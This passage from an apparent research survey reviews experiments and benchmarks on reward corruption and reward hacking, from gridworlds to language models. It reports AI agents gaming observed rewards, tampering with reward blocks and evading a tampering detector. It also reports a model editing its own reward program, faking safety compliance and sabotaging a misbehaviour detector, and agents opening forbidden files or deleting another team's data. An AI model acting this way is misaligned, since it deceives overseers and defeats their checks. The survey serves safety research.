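| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Prediction for an equal draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The last row follows from the definition of the quantilising agent. With one goal tile, two tiles read above the threshold, and the agent should pick each half the time, earning 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. It should earn 0.9 × 2/3 with two goal tiles and 0.9 × 4/5 with four goal tiles. The threshold should make no difference, because empty tiles read 0.1 and all three thresholds select the same tiles.

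Most of the results fit this prediction, except those for the two higher thresholds with one goal tile. An average of 0.049 is consistent with about five runs in 100 ending on the goal tile, when an equal draw would put about fifty there. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain it. The quantilising agent still earned more true reward than Q-learning in every case, but these results are a poor guide to choosing a threshold.

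The grid also doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem it illustrates. Everitt and colleagues took the threshold of 0.8 from their formula for one corrupt state in 25. That threshold limits the loss to 0.36 per step if most states are good, but at most four of the grid's 25 tiles were good. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, the agent lost about 0.85 of a possible 0.9.

### A bucket that makes every tomato look watered

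*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented small test worlds for eight safety problems. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested one of them, in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out, so it stays wet for about 33 steps on average. The agent's reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered.

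One cell contains a bucket. While the agent is in this cell, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, although the plants keep drying. If the agent stayed there for a whole 100-step episode, only about 5% of the plants that were wet at the start would still be wet at the end. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that really are watered.

The bucket is a simple delusion box. Unlike the wet shower sensor, it falsifies what the agent sees, and the reward program then correctly counts the plants in that false view.

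Leike and colleagues trained two agents with small neural networks for a million steps each. A2C adjusts its policy directly, while Rainbow estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does. Both learned to use the bucket to get a high observed reward, but did badly at actually watering plants. The agents also failed a grid version of the boat race, where they moved back and forth over one scoring tile and never completed the lap.

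These results show what happens when training succeeds in raising the observed reward. Leike and colleagues had to adjust the training settings considerably to achieve this. They also trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C was unstable. If they judged the runs by observed reward, they may have discarded some in which the agent never learned to use the bucket. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often an agent would learn to use the bucket in an ordinary training run.

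One could object that the test is unfair, because the agent gets no information that the bucket changes only what it observes. Its observations would be the same if stepping into that cell turned on a sprinkler that watered every plant at once, which would be an excellent solution. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the task in which the deceptive object is a sprinkler.

Leike and colleagues raise this objection and reply that they designed the task this way on purpose. Designers will often give real agents a flawed reward, and the researchers want an agent to work out what its designers meant. They argue that the task is possible, despite how it sounds, because an agent could have other information, such as a person's answers to its questions or reports about states it is not in. They require only that nobody gives the agent feedback on its behaviour in the test world.

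The reply defends the test convincingly but concedes much of the objection. By the No Free Lunch theorem, an agent with only its readings can't distinguish a bucket from a sprinkler, however intelligent it is. The failure of A2C and Rainbow therefore reflects a lack of information in standard training. Leike and colleagues say as much when they write that neither algorithm was designed for such problems. They also point out that such a fault doesn't correct itself. An agent that keeps falling into lava has an incentive to improve, because falling lowers its reward, but an agent under the bucket has no such incentive.

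### Flagging readings that jump too far

The spike-detection method of Mancuso and colleagues flags states whose readings differ too much from those of nearby states. In their first test grid, the five tiles in the bottom row each have a true reward of 6, but the left corner reads 11. Rewards on this grid may differ by at most 1 per step. The corner reads 5 higher than the other four tiles, which are one to four steps away, so it conflicts with all of them. Each of those tiles conflicts only with the corner, so the algorithm flags the corner.

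It then replaces the false reading with the lowest value consistent with the correct readings on other tiles. The tile above the corner reads 7, so the corner must be worth at least 6, which happens to be its true reward.

Mancuso and colleagues trained agents on two such grids with PPO, a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. On both grids, detection raised the true reward from 48 to 64 and lowered the observed reward from 73 to 64. This closed the gap between the two, but it took more training:

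| Episodes needed | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the false readings | 5,421 | 4,194 |
| Training on the true rewards | 31,410 | 45,310 |
| Detection with the false readings | 57,000 | 94,380 |

Detection needed 1.8 to 2.1 times as many episodes as training on the true rewards, though Mancuso and colleagues warn that such counts are noisy. Still, the plain agent settled on a bad policy at least ten times faster than the protected agent found a good one, because it only had to move straight to a corner.

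The method fails if the designers choose unsuitable distances. If they allowed rewards to change by 5 per step, the false corner would be consistent with its neighbours. If they allowed only 0.5, the algorithm would find conflicts between accurate tiles that read 6 and 7.

Another weakness of the version that learns during training is that it checks only one path at a time. Suppose a robot starts in a hall where its reward reading is correct and steps straight into the shower, where the reading is false. The path's two states conflict with each other once, so counting conflicts can't identify the false reading. The guarantee for this version assumes that false readings can be distinguished from true ones on every path the agent might take.

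### Storing the reward in two movable blocks

In the worlds described so far, the reward may be wrong, but the agent can't physically interfere with the signal. It can in REALab, a three-dimensional simulator from DeepMind (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The reward the agent receives is the distance along one axis between two blocks on the floor. A program sends a reward by moving one of the blocks, but the agent can push the blocks or carry them away like any other object.

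The agent's gain depends on which block it moves. If it moves the block that the program uses to write the reward, only the next reading is false, because the program then puts the block back. If it moves the other block, every later reading is false as well, because the program keeps measuring from that block's original position.

The agent's task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. To reach the large apple, the agent must stand on a sensor that unlocks a door.

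An agent trained in the standard way went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on the long-run value of each action and at each step chose the one with the highest advised value. It collected apples until it happened to come near a block, which it then picked up.

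The third agent behaved much like a robot that comes across the shower while working. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be more likely when an agent's job requires it to handle the things that produce its feedback. For example, a robot that has to scrub the bathroom can hardly avoid the place where its sensor fails.

Tampering is hard to define even in this simple world. REALab measures how inaccurate a reading was by comparing the number the program wrote with the number the agent read. This comparison doesn't show whether the agent moved the block to get reward or bumped into it on the way to an apple. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at true reward and comparing each agent with a baseline.

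### Asking about an action the agent does not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), by the same group, uses REALab to test a remedy. It replaces the reward with approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is in the long run. The agent takes the action with the highest expected approval now and doesn't add up later scores, so it has no reason to cross a room to reach a block, though it may still grab one within reach.

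Decoupling is meant to prevent this too. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, asks the supervisor about the second, and learns only from the answer. The feedback here is about a different action in the same state, rather than about a different state as in the last section.

Suppose the house robot is in the hall and is equally likely to go to the kitchen or the shower. The supervisor scores the kitchen 0.8 and the shower 0, but a wet sensor adds 5 to any score.

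| Action the robot asks about | Score if it enters the kitchen | Score if it enters the shower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 0.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Go to the shower | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

A robot that always asks about the action it takes compares 0.8 for the kitchen with 5 for the shower, so it learns to prefer the shower. A decoupled robot learns to prefer the kitchen because it compares 3.3 for the kitchen with 2.5 for the shower. The false 5 raises both averages equally, so the difference is still 0.8.

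The general proof is short. Let k be the action the agent asks about, d(k) its honest score, c the amount that corruption adds, and π(k) the probability that the policy chooses k. The learning rule multiplies the score by ∇ log π(k), the direction in which to change the policy to make k more likely. Because c depends on the action taken and not on k, the average update is

E[(d(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)] = E[d(k) · ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)].

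The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. On average, the agent therefore learns as if there were no corruption.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every answer. The original wet sensor doesn't do this, since it reads 1 whatever the true score is. With that sensor, the averages in the example would be 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the shower. The kitchen would still come first, but by half the margin. The margin would shrink further if the robot went to the shower more often, and would disappear if the sensor read 1 everywhere.

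The method has more trouble when an action raises only its own score, for example when a robot persuades its supervisor that showers are good for robots. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, and it doesn't hold exactly in REALab either.

They counted an episode as tampering if the written and read numbers differed by more than 10 at any point.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
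|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on true rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate roughly indicates how often tampering happens by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, matched that rate. Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval itself, which cut the tampering rate from 78% to 18%. Decoupling then reduced it to 6%.

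The approval scores were also unusually good. They came from the neural network of the agent in the last row, which had already learned the task from true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the robot never carries out, and would make mistakes. Each result is an average of two training runs, which varied somewhat, especially for standard training.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught every case when tested on an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent, penalising it whenever the detector signalled possible tampering and ending the episode if the signal was strong. The new agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cutoff. A detector that works on one agent can therefore fail on a later agent trained against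 it.

### Blocking the camera before scoring twice

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the agent has to prepare the false reward several steps ahead. The test world is a 16-cell grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then put both boxes in the hole.

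The agent observes a reward of 1 for each box. The true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so blocking the camera doubles the observed reward and reduces the true reward to zero. Each step subtracts 0.01 from both rewards, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

A MONA agent values an action only by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, and the overseer sees no use in it, so the agent doesn't do it. The agent can still plan ahead by following the overseer's foresight, but it gains nothing from a plan that only its own later rewards would justify.

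Farquhar and colleagues first calculated the best policy for each possible planning horizon, from one step to the full episode. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it increasingly blocked the camera. They also added random errors to the overseer's estimates. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with large errors, it performed well without blocking the camera for at least one horizon.

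A repeat of the comparison used neural networks trained by PPO. In the released data, by the end of training, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and did the job as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never scored twice and did the job as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

To test whether an agent might avoid the trick only because it never discovers it, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick in about the time it would have needed to learn the right behaviour from scratch. In another variation, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could safely plan. Designers wouldn't know how many steps an unknown trick takes, so they would have to choose the planning horizon cautiously.

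MONA only partly protects the house robot. It would stop the robot from crossing the house to reach the shower, because the overseer would see no use in the walk. But if the kitchen and the shower are one step apart, the overseer judges the robot's prospects to be equally good in either room, since the robot can begin cleaning on the next step. The immediate reading is 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, so the robot chooses the shower, and makes the same choice at every later step. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. The overseer could rate the shower lower, but would first have to realise that something was wrong with it.

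The overseer in these experiments was also nearly ideal, since its estimates came from a policy that was optimal for the true reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested a less informed overseer. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sample episodes, one to predict the intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the job as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

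This run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result therefore does not show whether a learned overseer would make the method safe, or whether the agent would start to block the camera once it became more competent.

### What a planted flaw can show

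Theory implies that a perfect maximiser will choose the corrupt tile once it knows the tile is there. The experiments show that ordinary learning algorithms also find such flaws and settle on them, even with limited exploration and approximate estimates. It would be surprising if an algorithm that fails in such a simple world succeeded in a real house.

These rates don't apply to real houses. The 78% in REALab depends on where the designers placed the blocks and how much reward the agent gained by moving them. The designers could have lowered the figure by putting the blocks behind a wall. We can't estimate how common such flaws are from any experiment where the experimenter planted the flaw and made sure the agent could reach it.

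Good results are harder to transfer than bad ones because, as Leike and colleagues note, a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none. Another reason for caution is that the most successful remedies relied on knowledge of the true reward. Mancuso and colleagues chose distances that suited their grid, Uesato and colleagues took their approval scores from an agent trained on true rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues calculated theirs from the ideal policy. The quantilising agent used only its readings and a threshold, and its results varied most from run to run.

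All of these agents also started with no knowledge of buckets, cameras or tomatoes. An agent that already knew that putting a bucket over its head doesn't water plants might avoid the bucket, or it might find it sooner.

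## Experiments with language models

A language model starts with that kind of knowledge because its training text covers buckets and tomato plants, and possibly the 2017 gridworlds. Researchers have tested whether such a model seeks a falsely high score from the start, and whether further training makes it do so.

### The tomato task in text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text. At each step, the model receives the grid as rows of characters, with an A marking its position, and picks one of four directions. They ran each of four models on the tomato task for 100 episodes of 50 steps.

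| Model | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The models' ranking by observed reward is exactly the reverse of their ranking by true reward. The two rewards differ only while the agent is under the bucket. The two were equal for Qwen3-235B-Instruct in every batch of episodes, so this model apparently never used the bucket.

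The prompts contained neither a goal nor a reward, so the results don't show that the other three preferred the false reading. The prompts gave the model its symbol, the four moves, the current grid and the last few steps. Since the models never received a score, they couldn't choose the state with the highest one. GPT-5-mini may have guessed that the odd cell in the corner was the place to go. Çağatan and Zhao left out the goal on purpose, so that the models would explore the grid instead of recalling a known test.

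GPT-5-mini's scores don't suggest that it settled on a false reading either. Çağatan and Zhao put the highest possible observed reward at about 55, and GPT-5-mini got a quarter of that, which implies that it spent between 9 and 12 of its 50 steps under the bucket. The maximum may be too high, because the original episodes lasted 100 steps. In the boat race, a model that completed its laps almost perfectly had an observed reward of 24, about half the listed maximum of 50. If the maximum for the tomato task should also be halved, GPT-5-mini was under the bucket for 18 to 24 steps, which is still less than half the episode. By contrast, the Q-learning agent on the 5×5 grid stayed on its corrupt tile almost all the time.

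Qwen3-235B-Instruct's clean result is just as hard to interpret, because a high safety score can come from misreading the task. In another of the tasks, the Thinking version scored high on safety because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for an item to collect and went directly to it.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether such results occurred because the models weren't told the goal, but only in the boat race. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its true reward rose from −9 to 22. The Thinking version reached 48 without being told, so they conclude that the missing goal is not the main problem. However, the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models, and the rest may only reflect that the Thinking version is better at the task.

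### What reward training did in other grids

Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four tasks that did not include the tomatoes. In their main training method, a model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and training then increases the probability of the behaviour in the attempts that received higher reward. This time the reward affected the model's behaviour, so these runs are a better test of the shower example.

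In one task, the shortest route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty of 30. The true reward always includes the penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, used the same task and gives the scores. Without a supervisor, the short route has an observed reward of 47 and a true reward of 17, while the detour is worth 41 on both measures. With a supervisor present half the time, the averages are:

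| Policy | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 32 | 17 |
| Take the detour only when the supervisor is present | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 |

Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25. In both cases observed reward exceeds true reward by about 15, as one would expect if the model crosses the tile whenever nobody is watching.

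Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, because the model settles on the short route before it discovers the safe one. This fits the smaller models. But the largest model had an average observed reward of 40, which is impossible if it always took the short route. It must often have taken the detour when the supervisor was present, so it had apparently learned both routes. More exploration would not have helped it, because the observed reward is 47 for the short route without the supervisor and 41 for the detour. Its run stopped before training had fully settled, so its final behaviour could have been different.

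In the boat race, models of every size learned to step back and forth over one scoring tile. The two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward of about 0. Completing laps properly gave an observed reward of 24, so, unlike in the shower example, the two policies had almost equal observed rewards. The models settled on the one they found first.

The third task had no false readings, but the smaller models still failed it. They learned to walk into the water around an island, which ended the episode early. This avoided the penalties for many further steps, so it scored better than wandering about without finding the goal. A low true reward therefore does not by itself show that the reward was corrupt. The fourth task also had a correct reward, and training worked well at every model size.

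Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including a method that credits individual steps, prompting the model to explore, and a longer record of past moves. None changed the outcome in the supervisor task. A small bonus for varied output did not affect the failures, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent.

Gallego tried a different remedy, in which the model's weights stay fixed but the model writes itself a new set of rules after each round of attempts. In one version the model receives only its observed reward, while in another it also receives a one-bit warning after each truly dangerous action. In a box-pushing task, the warnings raised the typical true reward from 35 to 43 for both models tested. The warning works like a report from a safe state, in Everitt and colleagues' terms, because Gallego derives it from the true reward.

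The warnings also remained fairly effective when many were false. When half of all harmless steps triggered a false warning, true reward fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the supervisor task. However, this noise only added warnings. The wet sensor makes the opposite error, so a monitor with the same fault would give no warning while the robot stood in the shower.

Gallego also reports that reflecting on reward alone led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to hack the reward in the boat race. But the observed reward fell from 10 to −5 while the typical true reward fell from 20 to −10, so the agent made a mistake rather than exploiting the observed reward.

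### When every sensor agrees

Giving a robot more sensors may not protect it, because one action can falsify all their readings. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explored this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

Christiano and colleagues describe a system that controls the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. People judge the system's plans by what the cameras will show, so a plan can score well because the diamond stays in place or because something in front of the lens looks like a diamond. To predict the camera images, the system needs a detailed model of the vault, which may well represent the diamond as gone even when the images appear to show it in place. The researchers ask how to extract that information from the system.

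The obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers in cases they can check. Two very different reporters would fit all these answers:

- One translates what the system's model represents about the diamond.
- The other predicts what a person would conclude from the camera images.

They differ only when the images would fool a person, and in those cases people can't supply a correct answer. The training data therefore can't separate them, just as the readings couldn't separate the two worlds of the No Free Lunch theorem. This problem looks more tractable, though, because the evidence that would settle the question may already exist inside the system, whereas the house robot has only its readings.

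Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research turned the idea into a test for language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four datasets of text examples. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and in some examples all the measurements are positive even though the outcome did not occur. A detector has to identify these cases without correct labels for the examples where tampering is possible.

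An example with invented figures shows where a detector could get its information. Suppose a house robot has three sensors that should all read 1 when the kitchen is clean. The robot cleans the kitchen in 60% of trials and tampers with the sensors in the other 40%, but it misses at least one sensor in half of the trials where it tampers.

| What happened | Share of trials | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
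| Real cleaning | 60% | all 1 |
| Successful tampering | 20% | all 1 |
| Failed tampering | 20% | at least one 0 |

In a quarter of the trials where all sensors read 1, the readings are false. If real cleaning never produces a 0, the designers know that every trial where the sensors disagree involves tampering. They can train a classifier on the model's internal activity to tell these trials from trusted examples of cleaning, then apply it to the trials where all sensors read 1. This works if failed and successful tampering produce similar internal activity.

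Roger and colleagues found methods that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but none reached the best possible performance. The approach also weakens once training rewards the readings, because failed tampering then gets less reward than successful tampering. Failed tampering becomes rarer, and the designers lose the examples they need for the classifier.

One experiment shows that a model's internal activity can contain the right answer when its output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts in how well true statements were separated from false ones, and 75% on questions harder than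 those used to train the classifiers. These models had learned the right answers and a habit of misreporting them, whereas a model that learned only from a faulty sensor might never represent the right answers.

### Training on false passes

The test program in a programming task is a natural counterpart of the wet sensor. It runs the model's code and reports a pass or a fail, but the model can sometimes pass without writing working code. Researchers have trained models on such tasks mainly to find out what else the models learn.

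In an early example, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattery to altering a checklist. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the program that computed its own reward, something it had never done in training. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), while a model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. The rate is low, but the comparison shows that mild gaming carried over to what Turner would count as interfering with the reward itself. Training the model not to flatter reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

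A November 2025 study by Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice by using programming environments from the company's real training runs. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the study. The researchers gave a model information about ways to manipulate its reward, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to fake compliance with safety rules, and when the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but not in programming.

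The researchers made cheating more likely by training only on tasks that could be gamed. In the main runs, they also kept only the tasks that were hard for the model to solve honestly, because this made it learn to cheat faster. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often an ordinary training run would lead to cheating. It provides stronger evidence about what happens after a model learns to exploit a false pass.

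Surprisingly, the harmful side effects became worse when the prompt strictly forbade cheating during training, and much rarer when it explicitly allowed cheating. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to associate cheating with deception. However, giving permission does not correct the false pass. A house robot allowed to stand in the shower might not start lying to its owners, but it would still stand there instead of washing the dishes.

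*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found a similar spread of gaming without reinforcement learning. Models trained on examples of harmless gaming also gamed tasks where doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. According to the post, the models may have recognised the situations as tests.

### How an unreliable checker trains a model

Anthropic's choice of hard tasks matters for a reason that simple arithmetic makes clear. Suppose an automatic checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever the answer looks like. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. Training favours right answers as long as

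a + b < 1.

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3, so the errors weaken the signal but don't reverse it. The condition concerns only averages and doesn't guarantee success. For example, the model from the first section that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped had a + b = 0.6.

Suppose the checker's only error is to accept any answer that contains a certain phrase. An answer with the phrase always earns 1, while an honest attempt earns p on average, where p is the model's success rate on that kind of question. If p = 0.8, the model faces the same choice as the house robot, between a kitchen that reads 0.8 and a shower that reads 1. This explains why the checker in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which accepted anything containing "python", did so much damage.

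On hard questions the phrase has a larger advantage, since p is smaller. The training method used by Çağatan and Zhao adds to this, because it scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

- If 8 of 16 attempts pass, each pass gets a score of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1.
- If only 1 of 16 passes, it gets (1 − 0.0625)/0.242 = 3.9.

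One false pass on a question the model otherwise always fails therefore pushes the model almost four times as hard as a pass on a question of medium difficulty.

The trick also doesn't have to be common at the start. If it appears by chance in one attempt out of 10,000, and training uses 16 attempts at each of 1,000 questions, it has about an 80% probability of appearing at least once. One appearance may not be enough to make the model use the trick regularly, but each one makes the next more likely.

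*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect false passes: extra tests that the model can't see, another language model acting as a judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. These results came from models that had already been trained. If a judge were used as part of the reward, training would favor evading it, just as training in REALab led the next agent to evade the tampering detector.

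### Two benchmarks with very different rates

By late 2026, several groups were measuring how often finished models cheat when they have the chance. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The security company Gray Swan also publishes a reward-hacking test, in which the lowest rate is 0.8%.

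Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives figures for two Claude models, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | CheatBench, September 2026 | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
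| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable | 46% (version 5.1) | 4.1% (version 5.2) |
| GPT Astra | 47% (version 6) | 0.8% (version 6.2) |
| GPT Sol | 72% (version 6) | 1.1% (version 6.2) |

For the three models that appear in both tests, the rates differ by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7. The much larger differences are all in the last three rows, where Gray Swan tested a newer version. OpenAI and Anthropic may have reduced cheating a great deal in a few months, but the size of any reduction can't be determined from these rows because both the test and the models changed.

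The two tests also count different things. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Its test counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

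CheatBench tasks include a planted clue that leads to forbidden material, such as another candidate's answer. In most categories, an agent counts as cheating if it opens that material, even if it doesn't use it. The overall cheating rate is the equally weighted average of the rates in ten categories. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematics tasks, which contributes 6.2 percentage points to its overall rate of 11.2%.

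Several CheatBench tasks also make honest success impossible. In one, the agent designs a protein and submits it to a checker that accepts only a few planted sequences. After seven rejections, Claude Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file containing them in its next step. Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary. If an agent can finish most of them honestly, it has less reason to cheat.

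Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect cheating as much as the choice of model. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the CheatBench prompts cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. Phan and colleagues also repeated an earlier chess experiment in which agents could secretly consult a chess program. The original prompt asked them to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent could do on its own. When the prompt asked only about their ability against other players, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 90% to 15%. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, kept the original request but added a definition of "your own ability". Astra used the chess program in all 20 games without the definition and in none of the 5 games with it.

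These results suggest that some of the measured cheating comes from confusion about what the task allows. Confusion can't explain all of it, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most tasks after being explicitly told not to, and Claude Opus 5 broke a rule it had just stated.

The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the results. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 42% with its developer's own software and 97% with a general-purpose alternative. A rate from either benchmark therefore describes how a model behaves in a particular setting. Phan and colleagues likewise say that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

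### How much of this is about false readings

Cheating only partly overlaps with preferring a false reading. CheatBench shows the difference because its categories relate to the score in different ways.

| CheatBench task | What the agent's score depends on | Is a high reading false? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting jigsaw pieces | a planted number unrelated to the picture | yes |
| Designing a protein | a match with planted sequences | yes, as a measure of design |
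| Factoring a number without code | the true factors | no, but the method may break the rules |
| Proving an open conjecture | nothing, because no program grades the proof | there is no reading |

The jigsaw task is the closest match to the shower example. The checker rejects the true count and accepts the planted number, so an agent that submits the planted number gets the best possible reading for a worthless answer. The task also resembles the six-room house, where one reading was too high and another too low. But the benchmark counts an agent as cheating if it reads the answer file or uses code to help with the count, so an agent that reads the file, recognises the number as nonsense and reports the fault is still counted as cheating. The published cheating rate therefore doesn't measure how many agents would choose the false reading over a count they knew to be right.

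In the factoring task, an agent that breaks the rules and finds the factors has cheated, but the reading is correct. One could still call this reward corruption, because the designers' true reward includes following the rules. That broad definition would cover not only the sensor in the shower but also nearly every broken rule that the score doesn't penalise.

Gray Swan's test also combines two kinds of cheating. A model can tamper with the scorer, which directly produces a false reading, or delete another team's file, which gives a correct reading of free space but does harm that the reading doesn't cover. Without a separate rate for each, the overall figure can't show how often a model prefers a false score.

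A more direct method is to use tests that only an incorrect solution can pass. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose programming tasks have tests that contradict the written instructions. The pass rate therefore measures how often a model ends up with a falsely high score. It still needs interpretation because, as Phan and colleagues point out, a model may notice the contradiction, repair the tests and openly say so, which is what many users would want.

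Rates on more natural tasks are lower. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published by Kunvar Thaman in 2026, includes shortcuts such as skipping a verification step during a longer job. Thirteen models took them in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Most of these models were older than those in CheatBench, so the lower rates don't show that natural tasks are safer. Phan and colleagues found that, on matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and acted less often on those they did find. A more capable agent explores more of its surroundings, so it is more likely to come across such clues.

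All these benchmarks depend on planted flaws, whereas *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for unintentional flaws in existing benchmarks. Its system, BenchJack, directs programming agents to search for ways to get a high score without doing the task. BenchJack audited ten prominent benchmarks and found ways to get nearly perfect scores on most of them without solving a single problem.

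## Cases found in practice

Wang and colleagues searched for unintentional flaws, but developers have more often learned of a flaw only because a system they were training had already found it. The flaws in the five cases below were also unintentional.

| Case | Observed result | True result | Cause | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | a very high score | never finishes the race | badly chosen measure | the boat visibly went in circles |
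| Robot hand | judges see a grasp | holds nothing | camera view without depth | not reported |
| Aircraft landing | no force on the aircraft | enormous force | number overflow in a simulator | near-perfect results came too soon |
| Program repair | output matches the target | program still broken | one candidate deleted the target files | many perfect scores appeared at once |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | no collisions | can hit anything behind it | bumper sensors only at the front | it visibly drove backwards |

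### The boat race

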